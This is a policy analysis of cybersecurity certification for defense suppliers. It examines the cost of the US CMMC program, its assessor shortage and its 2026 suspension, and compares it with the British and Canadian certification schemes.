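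Some help was available to contractors. GAO lists free help from Project Spectrum, a Pentagon advice service with 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, and from the National Security Agency, whose services have about 1,600 participants. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can go toward CMMC. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize $50 million for assessment grants, according to a commentary in DefenseScoop. At the Pentagon's price, that would pay for assessments of about 490 small companies.

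### Whether there were enough assessors

By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed their DIBCAC assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for that assessment. GAO counted 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead a team.

The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment at Level 2. On a three-year cycle, that is about 25,500 assessments a year, or 88 for each of the 290 lead assessors. Each would have to lead one every three working days, which is too fast to do the work properly. But demand would reach that level only after the last phase, and the Pentagon had spread the phases out partly so that the number of assessors could grow. The industry was therefore too small for 2028, but it is unclear from these figures whether it was also too small for November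 2026.

GAO criticized the Pentagon for not analyzing the risk of an assessor shortage. Officials told the auditors that assessor numbers were outside the department's control and that they hadn't known they were supposed to analyze the risk. They intended to waive the assessment requirement where it caused trouble. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of the program, and it recommended a documented plan. The Pentagon agreed in March 2026, but four months later it lifted the requirement for everyone.

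The suspension may also worsen the shortage. Firms trained staff and paid for their own assessments because the Pentagon had promised them customers. If it reinstates the requirement in a year or two, some of these firms will have moved on to other work.

### The argument over outside assessment

The case for outside assessors starts from the record of self-assessment, including the false scores in the Justice Department's settlements. CSIS also cites a 2022 review in which the Pentagon's Inspector General examined ten research contractors and found all ten in breach of the NIST standard. One failed objective out of 320 is enough for a breach, and ten contractors are a small sample, but the result fits the other evidence on companies that no one checks. Stacy Bostjanick, who dealt with contractors' objections to CMMC while working at the Pentagon, has said that too many companies gamed the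 old system, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors carry out clause 7012.

In its response to the Pentagon's review, The Cyber AB rejected the charge of bureaucracy. It described the program as a market-based system led by industry and offered to help cut unnecessary cost, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations by assessors. It also cited its own experience of implementing the 110 requirements and passing an outside check. The Cyber AB accredits CMMC assessors, so its support was expected. Its admission that assessors interpret the standard inconsistently is more informative, because it means two companies with the same network could get different results depending on the assessor.

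Bostjanick also answered the claim that small firms can't afford certification. She said more than 1,000 organizations had Level 2 certificates, and about half of them were small or medium-sized. Certification is therefore possible for some small firms, but those that certified early probably had the most money, the best networks or the most defense work to lose. The thousands that had not certified may be in a different position.

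The best argument against the program came from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who oversees it. MeriTalk reported that she told a conference on September 9, 2026, that "compliance doesn't equal security" and called compliance a check at one point in time. She added that CMMC had not addressed how to make a manufacturing line resilient against attack.

Davies is right on both counts. An assessor's findings describe the shop only during the visit, and an intruder can break in the following week. The assessors also barely look at the milling controller, on which the shop's income depends. The NIST standard protects the confidentiality of data, so a shop could meet all 110 requirements and still lose a month of production to an attack that stops its machines without stealing data.

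Self-assessment has the same weaknesses, so they are not a reason to prefer it. A company's own assessment is also a check at one point in time, uses the same 110 requirements, ignores the production line and lasts three years. The interim rules keep the weaknesses that Davies described and remove the independent observer. Her objection would support supplementing the certificate, for example with continuous monitoring of contractors' networks, which the commentary in DefenseScoop proposes alongside independent checks that small suppliers can afford.

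The Pentagon could test the value of outside assessments by comparing their findings with the scores companies had earlier given themselves. More than 1,000 companies have been through an outside assessment, and many of them must have posted a self-assessed score beforehand. The comparison would need care because the companies will have repaired their networks in the meantime, but it would be better evidence than either side has offered.

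### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, blamed the program's "paralyzing costs", and Kelly Loeffler, the head of the SBA, called it an "untenable barrier" for small business. Davies said the requirements drove small companies away from defense work, according to a news release from the Department of War. The Pentagon was also making a broader effort to buy faster and from more commercial companies. CSIS notes a practical reason as well, since starting the second phase on time might have forced the Pentagon to issue many waivers to keep buying.

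The suspension covered government assessments as well as outside ones. The law firm Troutman (2026) told clients to expect buyers to remove the requirements for the Level 2 outside certificate and the Level 3 government certificate from solicitations and contracts.

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and gave it 60 days to report. It first met on July 16. Its members came from the Pentagon's offices for acquisition, intelligence, information, legal, public and legislative affairs, and from the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name them or say how many there were, but she promised to publish their report.

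The Pentagon also asked contractors for comments by August 14. Its questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced, leaned toward lower costs. The Pentagon asked for changes that would "drastically reduce" costs and barriers without weakening the protection of federal data. It also asked whether self-assessments had made companies' security more dynamic or whether companies performed them only for compliance. The answers matter because the Pentagon now relies on self-assessments.

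On August 17, Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this was the wrong moment for any loosening of CMMC.

On September 3, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, made the pause binding by issuing a class deviation that ordered contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside assessments. Before this, they had an announcement and two memos to go by.

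Six days later Davies said that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than 3,000 people had attended its listening sessions. More than half of the respondents favored pausing CMMC and reforming it in some way. That is a modest majority, given that respondents chose to write in and many had compliance costs to complain about. Respondents who wanted a pause and some reform could also still want outside assessors. Contractors also complained that officials mark CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026).

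The Pentagon created CMMC through formal rules, after publishing drafts and taking comments, but suspended the central part with two memos. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026) argue in *Rulemaking by Memo* that under recent case law the suspension may not survive in court. If a judge agreed, the Pentagon might have to bring back the second phase or change the regulation through the slower formal process.

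Prime contractors can still ask their suppliers for certificates, because the class deviation is addressed to the Pentagon's own buyers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Among the primes, 23.3 percent were relaxing their demands on subcontractors and 39.5 percent were still deciding. Only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said their primes had paused the requirements, while 76.6 percent had heard nothing from them. Of all respondents, 78.2 percent either had an outside Level 2 certificate or were still working toward certification, and 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed down. Redspin has an interest in these results, and companies that answer an assessor's survey probably take certification more seriously than most. Even so, the low share of primes relaxing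 their demands suggests that a supplier who planned around the Pentagon's announcement alone could lose work.

### The task force's findings and the House hearing

In October the task force set out several short- and medium-term steps to deal with long-standing problems in the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). On November 18, small contractors testified before a House small business subcommittee. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told members that the task force had concluded, as he had, that clearer marking of CUI had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies that have to bear the costs.

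Lattie was quoted just under $200,000 for his own company, covering preparation, the assessor and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is almost $40,000 per employee and about a third of the SBA's figure, but a single quote for so small a firm can't show which estimate is closer for the industry. He said the threat was real and "the answer is not to lower the bar". He wanted the Pentagon to apply the requirements to the information that matters.

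Allison Giddens, co-owner of Win-Tech, a precision manufacturer in Georgia, described how the problem affects a machine shop. Her company sends parts out for specialized work such as heat treatment, and the firms doing that work need technical information. Customers tell Win-Tech to share only what is necessary, but an engineer can't cut up a drawing without losing details the work depends on. If one of these firms can't meet the requirements, the manufacturer may have to find a replacement, and there may not be one. Giddens asked defense agencies to mark controlled unclassified information accurately when they create it and to let subcontractors ask the government questions directly, with a deadline for answers.

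Better marking would lower costs for the shop with the bracket only if someone decided that its drawing was not CUI. The reform therefore works by taking companies out of the program, and how much it reduces security depends on how many of the present markings are mistaken. The complaints are evidence that mistakes are common enough to annoy contractors, but not of what share of markings are wrong. A Pentagon office could estimate that share by having engineers review a few hundred marked drawings.

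Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the IT reseller SD3IT, proposed another way to reduce the cost. Suppliers would work on sensitive files in a secure online environment maintained by someone else, so they would not each need a protected network. For the shop, this could replace the small server and much of the assessment. Giddens supported the idea because it would limit what companies keep after bidding on a job, but she pointed out that some paper would remain, since machinists work from printed drawings.

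The pause was still in effect when she testified, eight days after the second phase should have begun.

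## The British Cyber Security Model and Defence Cyber Certification

In 2026, the British Ministry of Defence told its buyers to accept certificates from outside assessors and asked every supplier to get one, while the Pentagon was removing outside assessments from its contracts. Under the Cyber Security Model, the ministry rates the risk of each contract, and the rating determines which security requirements the supplier must meet. The supplier then reports whether it meets them. Under Defence Cyber Certification (DCC), which opened in May 2025, an outside assessor can confirm that the supplier meets the requirements.

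### From the ministry's data to the whole company

Both parts grew out of the Defence Cyber Protection Partnership, which the ministry and its suppliers began in 2012 and formally set up in 2013. According to the partnership's brochure, the original plan was to assess the risk of each contract that involved the ministry's data and set requirements to match. The assessments started in April 2017 and at first covered only the ministry's direct suppliers, according to a Ministry of Defence guide (2018). From October 2017, any supplier that passed the data on to a subcontractor also had to assess the risk of that subcontract.

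The data in question was "MOD Identifiable Information", meaning electronic information that could identify a British defense capability, activity or person and that the ministry wanted protected. The requirements are in Defence Standard 05-138. Its third issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security for Defence Suppliers* (2021), sorted contracts into five risk profiles. Contracts without such information were "Not Applicable" and had no requirements. The other four profiles had 1, 17, 34 and 45 requirements. The bracket drawing would probably have counted as protected information, but the quantities and delivery dates in the order, which are FCI in the United States, normally would not have.

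From June 2021 this system ran in a reduced form. Suppliers submitted their answers on Microsoft forms or PDFs, and the Ministry of Defence suspended the yearly renewal. By 2025 the ministry required flow-down only for contracts with the highest risk rating, according to its *Interim Process in support of DEFCON 658*. A supplier that answered accurately in 2021 could let its security lapse for four years without having to update its answers.

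The fourth version of the model ended these arrangements. It is based on Issue 4 of the standard, which the ministry published in May 2024 "for information only". The ministry opened a new online service on November 3, 2025, but postponed the contractual start, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* (2025). Version 4 took effect on December 3, 2025, under the ministry's *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025).

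New contracts have used version 4 since that day. Existing contracts move to it on their anniversaries, when suppliers must repeat the yearly questionnaire. If the ministry has kept to this plan, nearly all of them will have moved by now. The move can be delayed because a supplier can't pass version 4 requirements to its subcontractors until its own customer has given it a version 4 level, so one late assessment at the top holds up every company below. In November 2026 the ministry described version 4 as live and version 3 as a legacy process.

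### How a contract gets its level

The British counterpart of the American clause 7012 is Defence Condition 658 (DEFCON 658), a contract clause that obliges the supplier to follow the model and meet the standard. The October 2022 edition defines the standard to include any later amendment or replacement, so a new issue can change suppliers' duties under contracts they have already signed. The Pentagon dealt with the same problem by holding contractors to Revision 2, while the Ministry of Defence held back the new issue for 18 months.

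The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* sets out the process. Suppose the ministry orders aircraft from the British company that sends the machine shop its bracket drawing:

1. The ministry's project team answers questions about the contract, and the answers produce one of four levels and a reference number. Both usually appear in the invitation to bid.
2. The aircraft company enters the number in the online service and completes a questionnaire about its own security. The service scores the answers at once.
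3. If the company falls short, it submits a Cyber Improvement Plan with its bid, giving the dates by which it will comply or the reasons why it can't.
4. The ministry takes the result, or the plan, into account when it chooses a supplier. Any agreed plan becomes part of the contract.
5. The company completes a new questionnaire each year, within a month of the contract's anniversary.

The aircraft company then assesses the risk of the bracket order to set the machine shop's level, and the shop does the same for the plating firm. Each customer judges its own order, so the level can change from one tier to the next. In the United States, by contrast, the plating firm would take on the same 110 requirements as the shop.

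Prime contractors enforce the MOD's cyber requirements before they buy. Suppliers to the British military product lines of Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, must either comply before they receive a purchase order or agree on a dated compliance plan with their Rolls-Royce buyer, according to Rolls-Royce's *Toolkit for MOD cyber requirements*.

The improvement plan makes the British model more lenient than CMMC, which was designed to let bidders postpone only minor fixes. A British supplier with a serious security gap can win the work if the buyer accepts its plan, so small companies don't have to choose between an expensive fix and losing the bid. But this also makes each contract's security depend on what the supplier can negotiate with a buyer who wants the goods. The ministry has asked project teams to allow for the new requirements when they set deadlines for fixes in the model's first year,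 so early deadlines may be generous.

DEFCON 658 also obliges suppliers to report incidents, so Issue 4 of the standard omits its predecessor's reporting clause. The old clause required a supplier to report in writing as soon as it knew or believed that an incident might have happened, and a subcontractor also had to tell the company that hired it. Both duties were stricter than those in the American clause.

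### The four levels

The requirements at each level come from Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024).

| Level | Assessed risk | Requirements | Basic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Basic | Very low | 3 | Cyber Essentials |
| 1, Foundational | Low to moderate | 101 | Cyber Essentials |
| 2, Advanced | High | 139 | Cyber Essentials Plus |
| 3, Expert | Substantial | 144 | Cyber Essentials Plus |

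The standard's introduction gives the number of requirements at the top two levels as 138 and 143, but its table contains 139 and 144. IASME, the British company that runs the certification scheme, also uses the higher figures.

Cyber Essentials is the British government's basic security certificate, open to companies in any industry. It covers firewalls, secure settings, security updates, user access and protection against malicious software, and companies renew it every year. For the Plus version, an assessor also tests the company's systems. At Level 0, the supplier must hold the certificate, handle personal data lawfully, and build resilience against attacks and failures into its systems. The resilience requirement is so broad that companies and assessors could easily disagree about what satisfies it.

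Most of the work begins at Level 1, where the supplier must scan its systems for weaknesses every month, review its list of approved software every 90 days, keep logs for a year, and hire experts at least once a year to try to break into its internet-facing systems. The logging requirement alone has nine parts, so meeting the 101 British requirements is not necessarily less work than meeting the 110 American ones.

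From Level 2 up, the supplier must test at least once a year whether someone could get data out of its network through authorized or covert channels. Level 3 adds six requirements, which replace one of the existing ones. The new requirements include threat intelligence and automatic detection of unauthorized changes to critical software. Around-the-clock monitoring is probably the most expensive of them, since it takes staff or a hired service at night and on weekends.

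The machine shop's four gaps fall at different levels. It installs security updates only when someone remembers, so it would probably fail Cyber Essentials and miss even Level 0. Its workstations don't lock themselves, which breaks a Level 1 requirement. The machinists log in with only a password, which would fail at Level 2, the first level to require a second proof of identity for critical systems. Level 1 requires one only for connections from outside. Level 2 also explicitly requires protecting drawings sent to the plating firm. Level 1 has only a general requirement to protect transmitted data, which an assessor might or might not read as requiring encryption.

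### Certifying a company that has to keep working

Version 4 changed what the ministry asks suppliers to protect. Under CMMC, the shop could have only its small drawing network assessed, but IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions* rule this out for DCC. DCC covers the whole organization and everything it needs to operate, whether for the ministry or for civilian customers. If the shop can't work without its payroll system or milling machines, they are in scope. If an old machine controller can't meet a requirement, the assessor may accept other safeguards.

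The British standard partly addresses Kirsten Davies's complaint that CMMC neglected the production line. It requires backups and recovery plans from Level 1, and yearly tests of those plans from Level 2. A machine shop that meets Level 2 has a better chance of making parts again a week after an attack, which matters to an air force that needs spares.

Because of its wider aim, the model also covers companies that hold no sensitive data. Under Issue 3, an order to a steel merchant who never sees the drawing could have been given the "Not Applicable" profile. Issue 4 abolished that profile, so the lowest result is now Level 0, which requires Cyber Essentials.

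After suppliers asked what "the whole organization" covered, the Ministry of Defence replaced the standard's introduction in March 2026. *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) applies the requirements to "business-critical operations" across a single legal entity. These are the activities and systems whose loss or compromise would seriously harm the supplier's ability to operate. Each supplier decides which ones qualify and must justify its decision.

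This definition leaves a gap for stolen data because it tests whether a loss would harm the supplier, while a thief who copies a drawing mainly harms the ministry. Suppose the shop keeps the drawings from finished orders on an old computer in a storeroom. It could work without that computer indefinitely, so it could argue that the computer is outside the scope. The assessor may reject the argument, and other contract terms, such as the ministry's letter listing the contract's sensitive aspects, may still protect the drawings. A buyer who cares about particular files should read the scope statement as well as the certificate.

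The assessment has two phases. In the first, the shop explains how it meets each requirement and submits evidence. This phase doesn't count toward the result, and the assessor may let the shop correct its answers. In the second, the assessor checks whether the shop does what it described, using samples the assessing firm picks at random. The firm may point out gaps, but it can't assess a company whose defenses it set up or manages. The certificate lasts three years, and the company must confirm each year that it still complies. Moving to a higher level requires a complete new assessment. IASME sets no standard prices, so there is no British figure to compare with the American estimates.

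### How voluntary the certificate is

A supplier without a certificate can still bid. IASME describes DCC as "currently not mandatory", and suppliers qualify for contracts through the ordinary questionnaire. The Ministry of Defence, however, reserves the right to demand certification in a particular procurement, and it expects Level 0 to become a baseline for defense suppliers. Its *Cyber Improvement Plan (CIP)* also instructs any supplier without certification at the required level to submit an improvement plan. These statements are consistent if certification is optional until a buyer asks for it, and a supplier that lacks it at that point can still offer a plan.

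In May 2026 the ministry's director of cyber defense, Eleanor Fairford, wrote on the blog of the ministry's technology organization that she had asked all industry partners to reach Level 0 by December 31, 2026 (Defence Digital, *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification*, 2026). She wanted prime contractors to schedule any higher levels for their subcontractors after that date. Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026) repeated the request in July. The request is not a contract term, so missing the date does not breach a contract.

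The Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), also known as Industry Security Notice 2026/02, instructs buyers to treat a valid certificate as proof that the supplier meets the standard, provided that its level is at least as high as the contract requires. A Level 2 certificate therefore satisfies contracts at Levels 0, 1 and 2. A company with twenty contracts can show every buyer the same certificate instead of proving its compliance separately for each contract. The notice was still in force on December 2, 2026, when the ministry last updated *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), its running list of such notices.

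Certified companies must still complete the full questionnaire for each contract because the online service does not yet recognize certificates. The ministry hopes to change this in due course.

According to IASME, the questionnaire and the assessment use the same questions, apart from small differences between versions. The ministry could use this duplication to compare companies' own answers with assessors' later findings on each requirement. Companies that apply for certification are probably better prepared than the rest, so the comparison would understate the errors in self-assessment across all companies.

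It is hard to tell how far the scheme has spread. The ministry's anniversary post praised the "rapid growth" of the network of assessors but gave no number of certified companies. Professional Security's *Defence cyber certification* reports that Bridewell, a cyber security consultancy, was among the first to reach Level 2. A firm that sells security advice would be expected to pass early, so its certification is weak evidence of how machine shops are progressing. The scheme was also slow to open. Only Level 0 was available at launch, and IASME scheduled Levels 2 and 3 for the end of July 2025 and Level 1 for the end of August. Without a count of certified companies, nobody outside the ministry can judge whether its December deadline was realistic.

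### What carries over from other standards

Suppliers had asked the ministry for years to accept the certificates they already held. Its fullest answer is the Defence Cyber Protection Partnership's *Guidance for adopting other standards to meet requirements of DefStan 05-138* (2019), which compares the British requirements with the American NIST SP 800-171 and with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It concludes that neither can replace DefStan 05-138 as a whole, but that suppliers can reuse individual safeguards. One difficulty is that a company chooses the scope of its ISO 27001 certification, so a certificate may cover a single department.

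The guidance pairs 16 British requirements with American ones. According to the guidance, suppliers could adopt the American version of 12 of these without a significant effect. Three examples show how this would affect the shop if it had already passed an American assessment.

The first is a full match. The British standard of the time required a policy on exchanging information through removable media, such as USB sticks. American requirement 3.8.7 is to control the use of removable media on the company's systems, and the partnership found no significant difference. The shop could show the British side the same written policy and workstation settings. It would still have to answer the British questionnaire and check that the policy applied outside its two assessed workstations.

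Remote access is a partial match. The British requirement, M.12, was for a policy to control remote access to networks and systems. The partnership found no single American equivalent, but it found that two American requirements together would satisfy M.12. They are to block all network traffic except what the company has expressly allowed, and to monitor traffic for signs of attack. The shop could reuse its firewall rules and monitoring records, though it would have done more work than M.12 asked for. It would also be wise to write down who may connect from outside, since M.12 calls for a policy. The partnership seems to have missed a closer match, American requirement 3.1.12, which is to monitor and control remote access sessions.

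The third example, on administrators' log-ins, shows how much the result depends on the person drawing up the table. The British requirement was for administrators to use secure connections and a second proof of identity. In its table, the partnership paired this with two American requirements and advised against adopting them. In a worked example a few pages later, it kept one of the two, replaced the other with a requirement to encrypt remote sessions, and concluded that the new pair would meet the British requirement.

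Issue 4 has since changed some of these results. The removable media requirement now also includes an inventory of the devices, encryption, and a ban on any device that the company doesn't own or hasn't authorized, so requirement 3.8.7 alone no longer covers it. The requirement for a second proof of identity now applies to critical systems across the company. The shop could reuse its evidence that the machinists need phone codes to open the drawings, but it would need new evidence for the computers that handle orders and wages.

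The Ministry of Defence's current comparison, *Mapping document* (2024), marks where Issue 4 aligns fully or partly with other standards, so that suppliers can reuse evidence. It covers ISO 27001 and Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, although the ministry lists Revision 2, not Revision 3, among the sources of Issue 4 itself. American contracts still require Revision 2, so a company that holds them would have to work out which Revision 3 requirement corresponds to each piece of its Revision 2 evidence before it could use the British table.

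IASME accepts evidence from other schemes but says no other certificate gives direct compliance with the standard. The Pentagon likewise does not accept foreign certificates in place of its own. Companies from outside Britain may apply for DCC but go through the same assessment.

Britain has accepted a foreign standard for a narrower purpose. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) told members of its security program for defense suppliers that meeting the program's entry-level computer standards was enough for handling British information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the more sensitive part of Britain's lowest grade. The two governments had a security arrangement, and the British ministry kept the right to add requirements to particular contracts. This recognition concerned the handling of information and predates Issue 4, so an Australian supplier can't assume that meeting the same standards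 would satisfy a British Level 1.

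## The Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification

Canada based its program on the same family of American standards as CMMC, and it asked the Pentagon to recognize its certificates before it had issued any. The Pentagon's final CMMC rule excluded this recognition, although Canada should have been among the first allies to get it if recognition depended mainly on having similar requirements.

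### Three levels, one in use

The Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification (CPCSC) protects "specified information", meaning unclassified information that a Canadian authority identifies in a contract as needing protection. It can include technical data and also contract details not meant for publication, which the Pentagon would treat as FCI. The buyer must identify the information in the contract. If buyers do this carefully, Canadian suppliers may avoid some of the confusion over markings that small American contractors described to Congress.

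Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that buys for the rest of the government, leads the program. The Department of National Defence rates the risk of its contracts and sets a certification level for each. The information on levels comes from the Government of Canada's *Program Overview*, and the dates come from its *Additional information and support for suppliers about cyber security* and related pages.

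| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | How often | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | The supplier | Every year | Available since April 1, 2026, and in some contracts since the summer |
| 2 | 98 | An outside firm accredited by the Standards Council of Canada | Every three years, with a yearly statement | Due in some contracts from spring 2027 |
| 3 | 200 | The Department of National Defence | Every three years, with a yearly statement | Due in some contracts between April 2027 and March 2028 |

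The figure for Level 3 may still change, since the government describes Levels 2 and 3 as under development. The law firm MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) put it at more than 130, close to CMMC's 134. The schedule has already changed, as an earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Cyber security certification for defence suppliers in Canada* gave spring 2026 as the date Level 2 would enter some contracts, a year earlier than the present plan.

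A supplier can bid without Level 1 certification but must have a current declaration in its profile on the government's purchasing site before it receives the contract. The Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements* estimates that a company already familiar with the rules can finish the self-assessment in less than an hour.

Suppose a Canadian aircraft company orders the bracket from the machine shop. The shop would fail Level 1 because it installs security updates only when someone remembers, and because its machinists use only passwords to log in to the server that stores the drawing. Canada requires a second proof of identity for that login at Level 1, while CMMC first requires one at Level 2. A code sent by text message would meet the Canadian requirement. The 13 Level 1 requirements do not include encrypting the drawings that go to the plating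 firm, so the shop could keep sending them unencrypted.

The government gives work on military platforms as an example of high risk, so the bracket order would probably need Level 2 if that level were available. Until spring 2027, the customer can ask the shop for no more than a self-assessment against 13 requirements, while a Pentagon customer can ask for one against 110. Canada has other safeguards for military work, such as the Controlled Goods Program, which inspects companies that hold certain military goods and technical data.

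### What Revision 3 changed

The requirements come from ITSP.10.171, *Protecting specified information in non-Government of Canada systems and organizations* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025). The Centre describes it as a Canadian version of NIST SP 800-171 with no substantial technical changes. That is accurate for Revision 3, which NIST (2024) finalized in May 2024. The Canadian text keeps NIST's numbering, including the numbers left empty by withdrawn requirements.

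CMMC still uses Revision 2, but the Government of Canada's *Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026) describes the Canadian standards to suppliers as "technically identical" to the controls behind CMMC. A supplier that took this literally could prepare for the wrong edition.

Revision 2 has 110 requirements and Revision 3 has 97, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. The 98th requirement in the Canadian standard is probably the one for a dedicated administration workstation, a computer that the technician uses only to manage the system, which NIST's standard does not include.

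The lower total is misleading, because NIST folded many of the withdrawn requirements into others. Revision 2 has four requirements on passwords, while the Canadian standard has one in six parts. NIST also split some requirements. Requirement 3.5.2 in Revision 2 covers verifying the identities of users, processes and devices, but the Canadian standard puts devices in a separate requirement. Three of the 17 groups of requirements in Revision 3 are new, covering planning, the purchase of systems and services, and risks from the company's own suppliers.

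GovWin IQ's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* counts 33 withdrawn requirements and 19 new ones. That would leave 96 requirements, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off. The number of findings an assessor must make is a better guide to the work involved. Summit 7's *NIST 800-171 Revision 3* counts 422 findings under Revision 3, almost a third more than the 320 under Revision 2.

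The most important change for recognition is in how the standard sets deadlines and other conditions. Revision 2 often required companies to do something "periodically". Revision 3 dropped that word, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3* points out, and left blanks where an agency can write in a number or a condition. NIST calls these blanks organization-defined parameters. For example, companies must install security updates within a certain time after their release, and the standard leaves the time blank. Mondaq counts 49 parameters and Summit 7 counts 88, probably because some requirements contain several blanks.

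An appendix to the Canadian standard lists the blanks but gives no values for them. If no department fills one in, the supplier must choose the value itself. One supplier could then allow a week to install updates and another three months, and both could pass.

### One encryption requirement in two texts

Requirement 3.13.11 covers encryption in both editions. Revision 2 requires cryptography validated under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which means that an approved laboratory must have tested the particular product, however strong its encryption method. Revision 3 only recommends validated products, according to FutureFeed's *NIST Releases Final Versions of SP 800-171 Rev. 3*. The Canadian version also recommends validation but requires "organization-defined types of cryptography", which is another blank to be filled in.

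Suppose the machine shop fixes its third gap by sending drawings to the plating firm through a file-transfer service. The service uses a strong, modern encryption method, but its maker never had the product validated. If the Canadian government has filled the blank with a list of approved methods that includes this one, the shop passes in Canada. An American assessor would have to fail the same service. The shop could still get conditional status under CMMC's rules, but it would have to replace the service within 180 days.

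The reverse case is less clear. A shop that uses a validated product meets the American requirement and would probably satisfy a Canadian assessor too, since Canada recommends such products and runs the validation program jointly with NIST. But a validated product can offer several encryption methods. If a Canadian contract specified one of them, the American certificate wouldn't show which one the shop had enabled, so the Canadian assessor would have to check the settings.

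### Canada's request and the American answer

Canada originally wanted a single certification for the Canadian and US markets. In *Government of Canada program for cyber security certification*, the Canadian Commercial Corporation, the state agency that helps Canadian exporters sell to foreign governments, describes the goal as mutual recognition with CMMC.

In its early 2024 response to the Pentagon's draft CMMC rule, Canada called reciprocal recognition "paramount" for a seamless and secure supply chain between the two countries, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Canadian government urges DOD to establish reciprocity* (2024).

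Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, covering the program up to June 2025. It reports that the final CMMC rule, which the Pentagon published in October 2024, would not allow bilateral recognition with another country's program, so the obstacle was not specific to Canada.

The refusal delayed the Canadian program because officials had planned it around recognition and had to redesign it for Canada alone. They moved the launch from January to March 2025. By the time of the evaluation, they had completed five of 26 planned deliverables on time and two late, and nine more were overdue. The Department of National Defence had not yet found a contract on which to test Level 1. Those involved also blamed the delay on a shortage of staff and cyber security expertise.

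Most contractors had told the government they would strongly prefer a program that the Pentagon fully recognized. Officials expected companies to lose interest without recognition, since those working for both countries might have to pay for two certifications. They thought small companies would suffer most. They also worried about the Standards Council of Canada, which recovers its costs from the firms it accredits and would earn less if few suppliers wanted certificates. These expectations come from nine interviews and two small surveys of people who worked on the program. They could not yet be checked against experience, because no supplier had been through a Level 2 assessment.

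The procurement department has also been negotiating with the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration to update the two countries' memorandum on industrial security. The evaluation doesn't say that recognition of certificates is part of these talks. Some of the officials suggested seeking recognition from Britain, Australia, New Zealand or the European Union instead, while another thought the programs differed too much.

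Canada offers the United States a limited version of the recognition it requested for itself. Case by case, it may accept a contractor's valid CMMC status in place of its own certificate, after confirming that the American assessment covered the required scope. It may also check particular requirements itself. Scope could easily be a problem for the machine shop. If the American assessment covered only the small network with the Pentagon's drawings, and the shop stored the Canadian drawing on its office server, it could not use its CMMC status for the Canadian contract.

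### The version gap or control of the assessors

Crowell & Moring's *Canadian CMMC?* (2025) argued that the two programs test contractors against "fundamentally different security standards" and that recognition did not appear feasible for now. The editions do differ significantly, and the encryption requirement shows what can go wrong if one government assumes they don't.

The difference between versions is a poor explanation for the refusal, though. The Pentagon finished its rule in October 2024, before the Canadian standard took effect in April 2025. If Canada's evaluation describes the rule correctly, the rule excluded every other country's program, whatever standard it used, so a Canadian program based on Revision 2 would also have been refused.

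Canada's conduct also suggests that governments can work around the gap. It is willing to consider a CMMC status based on Revision 2, and its conditions concern scope and the right to verify. This evidence is limited because Canada so far needs such a status only for Level 1, which has few requirements. It may become stricter when it has to decide whether an American certificate can replace an outside firm's check of 98 requirements.

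Controlling the assessors seems to be the harder problem. If an American assessment firm is too lenient, the Pentagon can put pressure on The Cyber AB, which accredited it. A firm accredited by the Standards Council of Canada would answer to a Canadian body under Canadian rules. If the Pentagon recognized that firm's certificates, it would be trusting assessors it had not checked and could not remove.

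The Pentagon may have withheld recognition because the Canadian program had no assessors when Canada asked for it, so the Pentagon would have had to rely on a system that did not yet exist. Canada's evaluation does not give the Pentagon's reasons, but this inference fits the timing better than the version gap does. The strongest objection is that the Pentagon already trusts Canada with a more sensitive decision, which visitors may see secrets, so it could presumably trust Canada to judge whether a contractor encrypts its drawings. But the existing trust rests on agreements and long practice.

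The July 2026 suspension has made the question less urgent, because there is no compulsory American certificate for a Canadian one to replace. For now, Canadian suppliers that handle CUI for the Pentagon assess themselves, as American suppliers do.

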